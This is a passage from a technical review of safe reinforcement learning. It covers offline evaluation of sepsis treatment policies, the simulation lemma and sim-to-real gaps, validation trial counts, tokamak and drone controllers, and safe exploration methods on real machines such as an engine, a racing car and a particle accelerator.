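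Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues made this criticism in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which uses sepsis as a main example. They warn that the estimates can vary enough to mislead, and that simple comparisons between patients who did and didn't receive the recommended dose can be confounded by a third factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

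Suppose, for example, that doses have no effect. Mildly ill patients receive low doses and 10% of them die, while severely ill patients receive high doses and 40% die. A policy that recommends a low dose for everyone is worthless, yet mortality is 10% among patients whose treatment matched its advice and 40% among the rest. The policy appears to save lives because physicians gave high doses to the patients they could see were very ill. Adjusting for severity solves the problem only if the records contain everything the physicians noticed.

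In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues examined what the policy would have done for individual patients and questioned whether its recommendations made clinical sense. Such a check can't show that a policy is good, but a physician reading a few dozen cases may spot a dangerous recommendation that would not show up in an average over thousands of patients.

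#### The vasopressin study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2025, had a much narrower aim. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues looked for a rule on when to add a second drug, vasopressin, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They derived the rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals, then evaluated it on 628 other patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals across the United States.

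The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of the patients in the outside hospitals, compared with the 31% who received it. It would usually have started the drug earlier than physicians did, and at lower doses of norepinephrine. The rule's expected reward, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was higher than that of the physicians' decisions. In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment was similar to the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

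This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the AI Clinician, mainly because it concerns a simpler decision. If the only decision is when to start a drug, 120 hourly decisions allow 121 possible treatment histories, since the drug is started in one of those hours or never. With 25 treatments to choose from, two decisions are enough to allow 625 histories. Many more patients will therefore have received treatment close to what the rule advises. Physicians can also read the rule and object to it.

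The rule still recommends a large change. It would give vasopressin to 87% of patients, whereas physicians gave it to 31%, so at least 56% of patients didn't get the vasopressin that the rule recommended. The evidence for the rule comes from the other patients, who may differ in ways that nobody recorded. A unit that starts vasopressin early may also give antibiotics sooner, which would make the rule look better than it is. Or physicians may have given vasopressin early to patients who looked especially ill, which would make the rule look worse than it is.

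A randomised trial could distinguish between these possibilities by randomly choosing which patients are treated according to the rule. But this would mean testing the rule on real patients, with the consent, monitoring and stopping rules that such experiments require.

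## Does training in simulation make learning safe?

A simulator can supply what a record lacks. The learner can give a simulated patient a dose that no physician has ever tried, see the result and try another. The argument that this makes learning safe has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Simulated failures hurt nobody.
2. The simulator is accurate wherever the policy goes.
3. A policy that is safe in simulation is therefore safe in reality.

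Simulated failures are harmless as long as the simulator is isolated from the real system, but inaccuracies in the simulator can still make the learned policy unsafe. A simulator can be accurate on average, or under every condition that engineers have checked, and still be wrong in the situations the policy reaches, because those situations depend on what the policy learns.

### The simulation lemma

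The simulation lemma bounds how much a policy's value in a simulator can differ from its value on the real system. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the standard bound and a tighter one.

Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the simulator gets the rewards right, and that the policy is fixed. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that the real system moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ under this policy, and let $\hat{P}(s' \mid s)$ be the simulator's version. The simulator's error is at most $\varepsilon$ if, in every state,

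$$\sum_{s'} \left| P(s' \mid s) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

For example, if a real stirrer has a 0.5% chance of jamming at each step and the simulated one never jams, the total difference is 0.01, because the simulator's probability is 0.005 too low for jamming and 0.005 too high for normal running.

The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of whatever comes next. This holds for the real value $V$ and for the simulated value $\hat{V}$. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels the rewards and leaves

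$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\left[V(s') - \hat{V}(s')\right] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \left[P(s' \mid s) - \hat{P}(s' \mid s)\right]\hat{V}(s')$$

The first sum accounts for the errors from later steps and is at most $\gamma D$, where $D$ is the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat{V}$ in any state.

The second sum is the new error at this step. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so the simulator can only put probability in the wrong place, and it misplaces at most $\varepsilon/2$. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so this part is at most $\gamma\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$. Putting the two together gives

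$$D \le \gamma D + \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad D \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 49.5 on a scale from 0 to 100. A simulator that misplaces half a percent of the probability at each step could therefore be wrong by about half the scale. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ reflects how much a single wrong move can change the value, and the other reflects the number of steps where one can occur.

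The bound doubles when the simulator is used to choose a policy. The simulator may overrate the policy it ranks highest and underrate the one that is really best, so the chosen policy could fall short of the best by up to 99.

### Why the worst case is often loose

Lobel and Parr point out that this derivation counts some errors more than once. It lets the simulator misplace another $\varepsilon/2$ at every step, which after enough steps adds up to more than all the probability there is. In fact, after $t$ steps the real and simulated distributions still overlap by at least $(1 - \varepsilon/2)^t$. Using the overlap, they obtain

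$$D \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon/2)}$$

For the same $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$, the new bound is 33.1. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the new bound is 71.2, while the older one is 247.5, which is uninformative because the scale only goes up to 100.

No bound based on $\varepsilon$ alone can do better, as the stirrer example shows. Suppose a vat earns 1 per step until its stirrer jams for good. The simulated stirrer never jams, so the simulated value is 100. The real stirrer has a 0.5% chance of jamming at each step, so the real value is 66.9.

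Most simulators do better than this worst case, which occurs only if the simulator makes its largest possible error at every step and each error confuses the best state with the worst. Many real errors are harmless or partly cancel out. Feedback can also help a policy correct for errors. If a real vat heats a little more slowly than the simulated one, a policy that uses thermometer readings can keep heating for longer.

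The lemma can also be too pessimistic because it ignores how far a wrong prediction is from the truth. Suppose a simulator predicts that a robot's foot will land one millimetre from where it actually lands. All of the simulator's probability is then in the wrong place, so the total difference is 2, the maximum, just as it would be if the simulator had put the foot in another room. For continuous systems, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) recommends measures such as the Wasserstein distance, which account for the distance between the predicted and actual states.

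For rare accidents, though, the lemma's accuracy requirement is hard to avoid. If a policy never breaks a limit in a simulator with error $\varepsilon$, its real risk could still be $\varepsilon/2$ per step. To show that this risk is below 1 in 10,000, $\varepsilon$ must be below 0.0002 in every state the policy reaches. Checking this from data alone would take at least as many real observations as measuring the risk directly.

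### How learners exploit a simulator's errors

A loose worst-case bound is less reassuring when a learner searches for the best policy than when it picks one at random, because the search can favor policies that exploit the simulator's errors. Suppose a warehouse simulator is right about 999 of the 1,000 routes a robot could take, but a missing wall makes the last one look like the fastest. A route picked at random would almost certainly be fine, but a learner looking for the fastest route would choose the one that the wall blocks in the real warehouse.

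Dann and colleagues explain this problem, called simulator exploitation, as a mismatch between two goals. Engineers who build a simulator from data usually minimise its average prediction error, but the learner's real performance depends on the errors along the paths it finds. A simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still mispredict one crucial transition, which the learner can visit again and again.

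The offline learner in the previous section also settled on the action it overestimated most, because it couldn't try that action and discover the mistake. A learner in a simulator can try the action, but the simulator gives the same wrong result each time, so more training only reinforces the mistake.

Dann and colleagues propose to train the simulator against an opponent:

$$\min_{\hat{M}} \; \max_{\pi} \; \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \right|$$

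Here $M$ is the real system and $\hat{M}$ is the simulator. The opponent looks for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, and the simulator's designers then reduce that difference. Dann and colleagues prove that finding this policy is a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is a one-step measure of the simulator's error. In their experiments, the method reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that matter most.

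Correcting the simulator addresses the right problem, but to do it a team needs real data from the situations where the simulator's predictions are least reliable. Collecting those data may be harmless in a warehouse with padded walls but could be dangerous in a chemical plant.

### Identification, randomization and robust training

A less demanding approach starts with the errors engineers already know about. In system identification, they measure the real system and adjust the simulator's parameters until the two behave alike.

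In *Contributions to the Adoption of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Real-World Robotics*, Gronauer (2024) trained policies in simulation to fly a small four-rotor drone, then ran them on the real drone without further training. Most policies that set the motor signals directly became unstable unless the simulated motor behaviour and delays were close to the values identified for the real drone. Policies that instead output a turning rate, which a conventional controller converted into motor signals, tolerated larger errors in the simulation.

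Some parameters are impossible to pin down or vary from day to day. Domain randomization deals with these by giving the simulator different parameters in each episode, so that the policy has to work across a range of possible systems. If $\xi$ stands for the parameters and $p$ for the distribution they come from, the aim is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p}\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right]$$

Robust training looks at the worst case in a set $\Xi$ instead of the average:

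$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\xi \in \Xi} J_\xi(\pi)$$

Suppose a simulator has 20 equally likely friction settings. One policy scores 100 at 19 of them and crashes at the other, scoring 0. A more cautious policy scores 80 at all 20. Domain randomization selects the first policy because its average score is higher, at 95. Robust training selects the cautious policy because its worst score is higher. But if the engineers leave out the setting that causes the crash, robust training also selects the first policy.

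Gronauer tested drone policies that had a memory of recent observations, known as recurrent policies, using raw sensor readings. They flew successfully in 66.7% of trials after randomized training and in none without it. Policies without a memory succeeded in fewer than 7%. Gronauer could predict the simulated drone's delay from the recurrent policies' memory, which suggests that they could work out some of the drone's properties while flying.

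Policies trained in a simulation without delays failed every time on raw readings, with or without a memory. With processed estimates of the drone's position and motion, the success rate fell from 100% to 66.7% without a memory and from 100% to 20% with one. Memory therefore didn't protect the policies from delays that were missing from their training.

Missing effects are a general problem because engineers can randomize only what they have thought to model. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) gives overheating as an example of a physical effect that is hard to simulate. If a simulated motor has no temperature, randomizing its strength at the start of each episode won't teach a policy that working the motor hard now will weaken it ten minutes later.

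Engineers often discover gaps between a simulator and the real machine only when they run a policy on the machine. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026) describes the usual cycle as identifying the system, training a policy in simulation, running it on the hardware, and refining the simulator wherever it disagrees with the hardware. This gradually improves the simulator, but in each round engineers run a policy on the hardware without having tested it there first.

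The paper also warns of "simulator lock-in", in which a team comes to depend on one simulator for both training and validation because supporting another costs too much. A policy that exploits an error in the simulator during training will then pass validation, because the same error is present there. A second, independently built simulator could expose the error, unless both leave out the same effect.

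### What validation costs

The remaining safeguard is to test the finished policy on the real system. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ with 95% confidence, the team needs enough trials $n$ that a policy failing at that rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Time at one trial per minute |
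|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 to about 47,000. The trials must also be independent and represent the conditions in which people will use the system. Thirty thousand flights on calm days are poor evidence of how it handles gusts. If the engineers retrain the policy, they can't assume the old result still holds.

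These tests can themselves cause harm. If a policy's real failure rate is 1 in 1,000, the team will see its first failure after 1,000 trials on average, and that failure may injure someone.

Simulated trials cost almost nothing, but even 30,000 of them support a claim about the real system only if the simulator is accurate, which is itself in question. They are more useful for rejecting policies, because a crash in simulation is a good reason to keep a policy off the real machine until someone has explained the crash. The absence of crashes is a much weaker reason to release a policy.

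### Controlling a fusion reactor

Some policies trained entirely in simulation have worked on real machines that are hard to control. The best-known example is the control of a tokamak, a ring-shaped device for fusion research that uses magnetic coils to hold a very hot plasma away from its walls. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave, Felici and colleagues trained policies to control the 19 coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, 10,000 times a second. They ran up to 5,000 copies of a physics simulator in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. The policies then ran on TCV without further adjustment.

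Degrave and colleagues put a lot of work into making their simulator accurate. They measured the delays, noise and voltage offsets of the real equipment and added them to the simulator. At the start of each episode, they varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current distribution within ranges taken from earlier experiments.

They also knew that the simulator was inaccurate under some conditions. If the plasma entered one of these, the episode ended with a large penalty, so the policy learned to stay where the simulator was reliable. They enforced operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, in the same way. The real power supplies could also get stuck at zero output when a current reversed direction. An extra reward term discouraged currents near zero, and the policy learned to reverse currents more forcefully.

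In a basic test lasting about a second, the policy had to change the plasma's current, shape and position. The typical error was 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 cm in the shape, well within the targets of 5 kiloamperes and 2 cm. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds, a configuration nobody had previously sustained on TCV. Degrave and colleagues considered learning from TCV's database of past experiments but noted that it contains little or nothing about new plasma shapes, so it would have been of little use for this configuration.

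These results show that a policy can transfer from simulation to a complicated machine. They don't give a failure rate, and Degrave and colleagues leave a formal analysis of robustness to future work. The method for avoiding conditions where the simulator is unreliable also depends on physicists knowing which conditions those are.

Lupu and colleagues cite balloon navigation, which Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2020, as a similar success. In both projects, human experts chose which parts of the physics to simulate, and the policies learned in simulation before anyone deployed them.

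In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025), Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues repeated the approach on a tokamak in San Diego. Training took less than 24 hours on 512 processor threads. In an early test with more heating than in the reference case, the controller kept the centre of the plasma in place for three seconds, but the plasma's outer edge moved significantly closer to the wall. The higher pressure had expanded the plasma, and the controller was producing 15% less total coil current.

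The simulator that trained this controller had no external heating, so the simulated plasma cooled during every episode. For a second set of controllers, Subbotin and colleagues took measured temperature and density profiles, scaled them by a random factor, and held them constant during each episode. These controllers kept the plasma's shape within 1.5 cm of its target and its centre within 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect on its position. The second set also used different reference conditions and fewer sensors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of changing the simulator, but the result is consistent with the first simulator having left out something important.

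The error statistics for the second set come from 11 plasma shots. Even if all 11 count as successes, the validation formula can't rule out a failure rate of 23%. This may be acceptable for a research machine whose operators tried the controller at the end of shots meant for other experiments, but it wouldn't be for a power station.

*Nuclear Fusion* published the DIII-D result in 2026, and *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites further work of this kind from that year on DIII-D and two other fusion machines, EAST and EXL-50U.

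### Two copies of the same robot

System identification assumes there is one real system to match. Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) show in *Physical Atari* that two machines built to the same design can differ enough to matter. They built a robot that plays Atari games by moving a real joystick while a camera watches the screen. Policies learned six games directly on the robot, with about six hours of practice for each. The team then tested every policy twice, once on the robot it had learned on and once on an identically built robot with another joystick of the same model.

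The policies did worse on the other robot in all six games. The difference was greatest in games that need precise timing. In *Pong*, the policy moved its paddle towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. Further training on that robot improved performance in the two games where the team tried it.

Javed and colleagues didn't use a simulator, so they didn't directly measure the simulation-to-reality gap. But a perfect simulator of the first robot would have produced policies with the same weakness. A manufacturer that carefully matches its simulator to one prototype therefore can't assume it will also match the thousandth unit, or the prototype after a year of wear. Thirty thousand successful trials on one unit also don't show that a policy will work on the others. Domain randomization might help if it covered the differences between units, but Javed and colleagues didn't test this.

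### Simulators learned from records

Where no physics simulator exists, engineers can train a neural network on records to predict the next state, then use it as a simulator for the learner. The learner can then practise without limit, but gaps in the records carry over to the simulator. If the records don't cover an action, they can't rule out the simulation lemma's $\varepsilon$ reaching its maximum of 2. The network still predicts a next state for that action, and the prediction may look normal.

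MOPO and MOReL, two algorithms from 2020, respond with pessimism. Both train several networks on the same records and use them to estimate where the predictions are unreliable. MOPO reduces the simulated reward there:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

where $u$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOReL ends the simulated episode with a large penalty if the networks disagree too much. This resembles the way Degrave and colleagues kept their policies out of unreliable conditions, except that a calculation takes the place of the physicists' knowledge.

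The penalty works only if the uncertainty estimate is about the right size. Suppose the reward is 1, $\lambda = 2$ and the uncertainty is 0.3. The adjusted reward is 0.4, which is low enough to steer the learner away. If the estimate is ten times too small, the adjusted reward is 0.94 and the penalty has little effect. Networks trained on the same records can also agree on a wrong prediction.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) found this problem in the Robotic World Model, a recent system that predicts the motion of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. Disagreement among the system's networks was a good guide to which predictions were worst, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68% for a well-calibrated estimate.

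Singh also trained new simulators on the recording released by the system's developers, which contains 200 seconds of simulated trotting and no falls. He trained policies inside three of these simulators and tested them in a separate physics model that stood in for the robot. All three policies fell in every one of 80 test episodes. Inside their own simulators, they had earned higher returns than a policy trained in the developers' network. That policy fell in only 10% of its tests. The new simulators had hardly ever predicted a fall, because the recording contained no examples, and the policies had moved far from the recorded states.

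More data didn't solve the problem. Singh generated six million transitions in the physics model, including noisy and random movements, and trained more simulators on them. One predicted the physics model more accurately than the developers' network did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. But when he ran the developers' walking policy in it, the policy fell in 39% of simulated episodes, compared with none in the developers' network. The policies he trained in simulators like this didn't walk. In one case the uncertainty penalty outweighed any reward for walking, and the policy learned to end each episode after a single step. Singh attributes part of the failure to two mistakes in his training procedure, so this is only weak evidence that six million transitions are too few.

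His last experiment gives better evidence about prediction accuracy. He made 18 copies of the developers' network and trained each a little further on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted both one and eight steps ahead more accurately than the original, but 13 produced policies that failed.

Singh's work covers one robot and one gait, with no tests on hardware. Even the best policies in his main comparison, which were trained only briefly, fell in 31% to 45% of episodes. Learned simulators can do better, and he notes that the system's developers have transferred policies trained from recorded data to a real robot. But a team can't tell from a low prediction error whether its own simulator is good enough. The most informative check in his study took a policy that was already known to walk and tested whether it still walked in each simulator. This ranked the simulators well, although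 it may only have measured how far each copy had drifted from the original network. It also requires a trusted policy, which a team building its first simulator may not have.

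## Learning by acting on the real system

A learner that acts on the real system learns what an action does by taking it, so it doesn't depend on the accuracy of a simulator or on what earlier operators tried. Its mistakes also have real consequences, so engineers have to restrict what it can do before they know how it will behave.

### Why engineers choose it

One reason to learn on the real system is that no available model is accurate enough. Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, trained a policy to run a single-cylinder research engine in a mode called homogeneous charge compression ignition. In this mode, the piston compresses a mixture of fuel, air and hot exhaust gas until it ignites without a spark, which saves fuel and produces little soot or nitrogen oxide. Some exhaust from each combustion stays in the cylinder, so one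 weak combustion can upset the next, and chance variation makes the process hard to predict. A controller has only milliseconds to plan with a model, so engineers have to simplify the model, which makes it less precise.

Real systems also change over time. In *Microsecond-Latency Feedback at a Particle Accelerator by Online Reinforcement Learning on Hardware*, Scomparin, Caselle and colleagues (2024) trained a policy to steady the electron beam in a ring-shaped accelerator in Karlsruhe. The beam current decays over time, which alters the position signal and the frequency at which the beam oscillates. Their simulator also left out the effect of an injection magnet that pushed the beam slightly off course, but a policy trained on the machine coped with it. In *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system*, Garg, Silvas and Willems tuned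 the heat pump of an electric vehicle on the vehicle itself. They say that settings worked out in advance may not suit a vehicle on the road, partly because parts age and manufacturing varies.

Existing records may lack the actions a team wants to study. In a second experiment, Bedei and colleagues wanted their engine to get half its energy from ethanol. Their earlier measurements didn't cover the necessary settings, so an offline learner would have had to extrapolate from other settings.

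### What the equipment imposes

A simulator can be paused while the learner chooses its next action, but a real system keeps running. At 1,500 revolutions a minute, Bedei and colleagues' engine completes a cycle every 80 milliseconds, and the settings for the next cycle must be ready in time. In the Karlsruhe ring, the electrons pass the sensor 2.7 million times a second. The policy there is a tiny neural network on a specialised chip, but its response still comes 2.8 microseconds after the measurement, by which time the electrons have gone round more than seven times.

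Updating a policy takes much longer than running it, so teams often alternate between the two. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) trained a small racing car on a real track. The car had to stop after every 20 steps, or two seconds of driving, while its computer updated the policy. Two laps provided enough data. They took about 10 minutes, including about 80 seconds of driving.

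| System | One decision every | Data collected | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 0.37 microseconds | 204,800 turns of the beam | 4 min 20 s |
| Engine | 80 milliseconds | about 50,000 cycles | about 2 h |
| Small racing car | 0.1 seconds | about 800 steps | about 10 min |
| Heat pump | at least 2 minutes | 7 or 8 trials per operating condition | at least 14 min per condition |

Collecting data from the heat pump is slow because its temperatures have to settle before a measurement is useful. Garg and colleagues accepted a result only after the system had stayed close to the chosen setting for two minutes.

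Equipment also wears out and has to be restarted. The engine's valves occasionally malfunctioned during training, and frequent misfires would have interrupted operation. Each episode at the accelerator had to wait for magnets that fire only once a second. Real systems are also harder to copy than simulators: the team that trained tokamak controllers ran up to 5,000 simulators in parallel, while Bedei and colleagues had one engine.

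### Limiting the average cost

The weakest safety promise comes from a constrained objective, which caps the policy's expected cost at a limit $\kappa$. A common way to train with such a constraint is to put a price $\lambda$ on the cost:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - \kappa\big)$$

Here $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's expected total reward and cost. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price according to how far the cost was from the limit:

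$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - \kappa)\big)$$

Suppose the limit is 1 violation per episode, the penalty per violation starts at 0, and the step size $\eta$ is 0.1. With no penalty, the first policy commits 21 violations per episode, which raises the penalty to 2. The next policy commits 11, which raises it to 3. The learner gradually becomes safer, but only because its violations keep raising the penalty.

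Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that many algorithms for constrained problems are safe only once training has converged. Other algorithms try to make every intermediate policy meet the constraint, but Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that these often neglect exploration and may therefore miss the best policy.

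A constrained objective is easy to use because engineers need almost no prior knowledge, only a way to measure the cost. It is unsuitable by itself if one violation could destroy the machine, because even after convergence the policy meets the limit only on average.

### Filtering each action

A safety filter checks each action just before it reaches the equipment. One type uses a control barrier function, a quantity $h$ that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem. It looks for the action closest to the one the learner requested, $u_{\text{req}}$, that doesn't make $h$ shrink too quickly:

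$$\min_u \; (u - u_{\text{req}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -\alpha h$$

Suppose a robot is moving along a line towards a wall at $x = 1$, and its speed is exactly what the controller commands, so $\dot{x} = u$. The distance to the wall, $h = 1 - x$, can serve as the barrier function. This distance shrinks at the robot's speed, so the constraint becomes

$$u \le \alpha\,(1 - x)$$

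With $\alpha = 2$ and the robot at $x = 0.9$, the highest permitted speed is $2 \times 0.1 = 0.2$. If the learner requests a speed of 1.0, the filter cuts it to 0.2. If the learner requests 0.1, or a move away from the wall, the filter changes nothing. The permitted speed falls as the robot gets closer, so the robot never reaches the wall, even if the learner always drives it that way. After one second of moving as fast as the filter allows, the robot is still 0.0135 from the wall.

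This guarantee holds at every moment for any learner, however badly trained, but it depends on the equation of motion being accurate and the filter acting often enough. If the robot is on a conveyor belt that adds 0.3 to its speed, it will still be moving at 0.3 when it reaches the wall, where the filter commands a speed of 0. If the filter acts only once a second, the robot travels at 0.2 for that second and ends up past the wall, at $x = 1.1$. A heavy vehicle needs a more complicated barrier function that leaves room for braking.

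Engineers therefore need to know where the limit is, how far the system is from it, and how actions change that distance, which is demanding for a combustion engine. Bedei and colleagues mention an earlier project that used a similar optimisation to filter a learner's actions on a diesel engine, but only in simulation.

### Exploring within confidence bounds

If engineers don't know how the system responds, the learner can estimate the response and keep track of how uncertain each estimate is. A Gaussian process is a statistical model often used for this. It predicts the result of an untried action from measurements of similar actions and gives a standard deviation, which grows with distance from the data. The learner may take an action $a$ only if even a pessimistic estimate is safe:

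$$\mu(a) + \beta\,\sigma(a) \le \text{limit}$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted value, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\beta$ sets the degree of caution.

Suppose the pressure in a vat must stay below 100 and $\beta = 2$. For heater setting 6, the model predicts a pressure of 80 with a standard deviation of 6. The pessimistic estimate is 92, so the learner may try it. For setting 8, the model predicts 90 with a standard deviation of 10. The pessimistic estimate is 110, so the learner may not try it yet. Trying setting 6 also provides information about setting 8. If the standard deviation for setting 8 falls to 4 and the prediction stays at 90, the pessimistic estimate becomes 98 and the learner may try it.

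The set of permitted actions grows outwards from a starting point that engineers already know is safe. It can't jump across a dangerous region, so the learner may never reach a better setting on the far side. In their proof, Vignola and colleagues therefore compare the final policy only with safe policies connected to the starting set by a continuous path of other safe policies.

The method also assumes that the system is reasonably smooth. If a valve sticks at setting 7 and the pressure suddenly doubles, measurements at settings 5 and 6 may not show that this will happen. The theory expresses smoothness as a bound on how complicated the unknown function can be, which engineers have to supply in advance. Data from the region explored so far can't confirm that the bound holds outside it.

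### Handing over to a backup controller

Engineers often have a controller they trust, even if it performs poorly. It can stand by while the learner acts and take over when the system gets too close to a limit.

*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) combines a learner, a backup controller designed from a physical model, and a trigger that switches between them. The trigger acts before the system reaches the real limit because measuring, computing and moving an actuator all take time. For example, suppose the pressure limit is 100, the trigger acts at 80, and the pressure can rise by at most 5 per step. If the backup controller needs three steps to take effect, the pressure can reach 95. If it needs five, the pressure can reach 105, which is over the limit.

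The backup controller hands control back once the system has returned to the inner region. The learner also trains on the backup controller's experiences, which go into a separate replay buffer. The closer the system is to its limit, the more of each training batch comes from that buffer. This makes up for how rarely near-accidents appear in ordinary operating data. Mao and colleagues tested the method on a four-legged robot, a simulated version of such a robot and a cart that balances a pole.

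In Evans and colleagues' racing car, a supervisor checked each steering command before the car carried it out. To prepare the supervisor, the team divided the track map into a fine grid of positions and headings. A program marked every position on the track as safe, then repeatedly removed those from which no steering angle led to another safe position. During training, the supervisor predicted where each command would take the car. If the result was outside the safe set, a conventional controller steered towards the middle of the track instead, and the learner received a penalty of 1.

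The supervisor corrected the untrained policy often but rarely had to intervene by the end of the two laps. The team then removed the supervisor to test the policy alone. In simulated tests on one track without the supervisor, policies trained this way completed 95% of laps without a collision, compared with 70% for policies trained in the usual way, by crashing and restarting. The supervisor made training safe, but nothing guarantees that the policy learned to avoid every crash the supervisor would have prevented.

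A backup controller protects the system only if it works from every state in which it might have to take over. Mao and colleagues criticise earlier designs for assuming that theirs do, even when conditions such as freezing rain make the physical model badly wrong. Their backup controller adjusts its model to the system's state at each takeover. It still needs equations of motion to adjust, which include a term for unmodelled errors.

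### Does this knowledge amount to a model?

A sceptic could argue that engineers who know enough to keep a learner safe already have a model and might as well train the policy in simulation.

The first part of this objection is largely right. A barrier function needs an equation of motion, confidence bounds need a set of plausible systems, and the racing car's supervisor predicts where the car will go. Vignola and colleagues say that safe exploration is generally ill-posed without prior knowledge, because nobody can certify any policy as safe. The constrained objective needs no model, but only because it does not guarantee safety during training.

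But a model that is good enough to prevent accidents can be much too crude for training. Suppose the robot near the wall moves at half the commanded speed. The filter still keeps it away from the wall, because the filter needs only an upper bound on how fast the robot can approach, and the commanded speed is one. Similarly, the car's supervisor used a simple model that assumed no sideways slip at the start of each prediction, and Mao and colleagues' backup controller deals only with functions that affect safety. A simulator based on the robot filter's equation, however, would predict that every journey takes half as long as it really does, and a policy trained in it would get its timing wrong.

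A crude model makes the learner more cautious than necessary. If the engineers' upper bound is ten times too high, the robot will creep towards a wall that it could safely approach much faster.

A more serious problem is how to get the knowledge. Physics can supply the equation for a robot on a track, but for some systems, the only way to find the limits is to cross them. The danger then occurs while taking measurements before training, rather than during training itself.

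### A combustion engine

Bedei and colleagues faced this problem with their engine. Cylinder pressure that rises too quickly can damage mechanical parts, so they set a limit of 5 bar per degree of crankshaft rotation. They also wanted to avoid misfires, which aren't directly harmful but interrupt operation. Nobody knew beforehand which settings would exceed the limit or cause a misfire, and this depended on how the previous combustion had gone.

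#### Mapping the limits

Before reinforcement learning began, a separate measurement program explored the engine's settings. It started at a stable point and moved outwards step by step in fixed directions, keeping separate results for different types of preceding combustion. When the engine exceeded the pressure limit or misfired, the program recorded the distance and turned back.

One violation doesn't locate a limit exactly, because combustion varies by chance. The program therefore averaged the distances of all the violations in each direction:

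$$R_{\text{lim}} \leftarrow \frac{z\,R_{\text{lim}} + R}{z + 1}$$

Here $R$ is the distance at which the latest violation occurred and $z$ is the number of earlier violations. If the first two violations occurred at an average distance of 0.6 and a third occurs at 0.9, the estimate becomes 0.7.

The measurements took 68,000 engine cycles, or about an hour and a half at 1,500 revolutions a minute. The map therefore came from real violations of the limits, though the program approached the limits gradually from the safe side. Bedei and colleagues call the need for extensive prior measurements a key limitation of their method.

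#### The safety monitor

The learner controls three settings in each cycle: how long the gasoline injector stays open, how long the ethanol injector stays open, and the valve timing, which determines how much exhaust stays in the cylinder. The learner receives eight numbers, including the load the engine should produce, the load it has just produced and the maximum rate of pressure rise. It uses DDPG, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions that explores by adding random noise to the policy's output.

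Each proposed action has a distance and a direction from the stable starting point. The monitor finds the nearest directions on the map and averages their limits. Directions count for more if they are closer to the proposed one or if the program observed more violations along them. The monitor then adds a tolerance of 0.15:

$$R_{\text{safe}} = 0.15 + \sum_l w_l\, R_{l,\text{lim}}$$

If the weighted average is 0.55, for example, the learner may go as far as 0.70. If it proposes an action at a distance of 0.9, the method pulls the action back to 0.70 in the same direction and penalises the learner. This nearest-neighbour method needs so little computation that it can check every action in time.

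Bedei and colleagues set the tolerance to allow small violations because they considered the measured limits conservative and wanted the learner to discover the boundary itself, while the monitor prevented larger and potentially harmful violations. They chose the value of 0.15 from experience, so it carries no formal guarantee.

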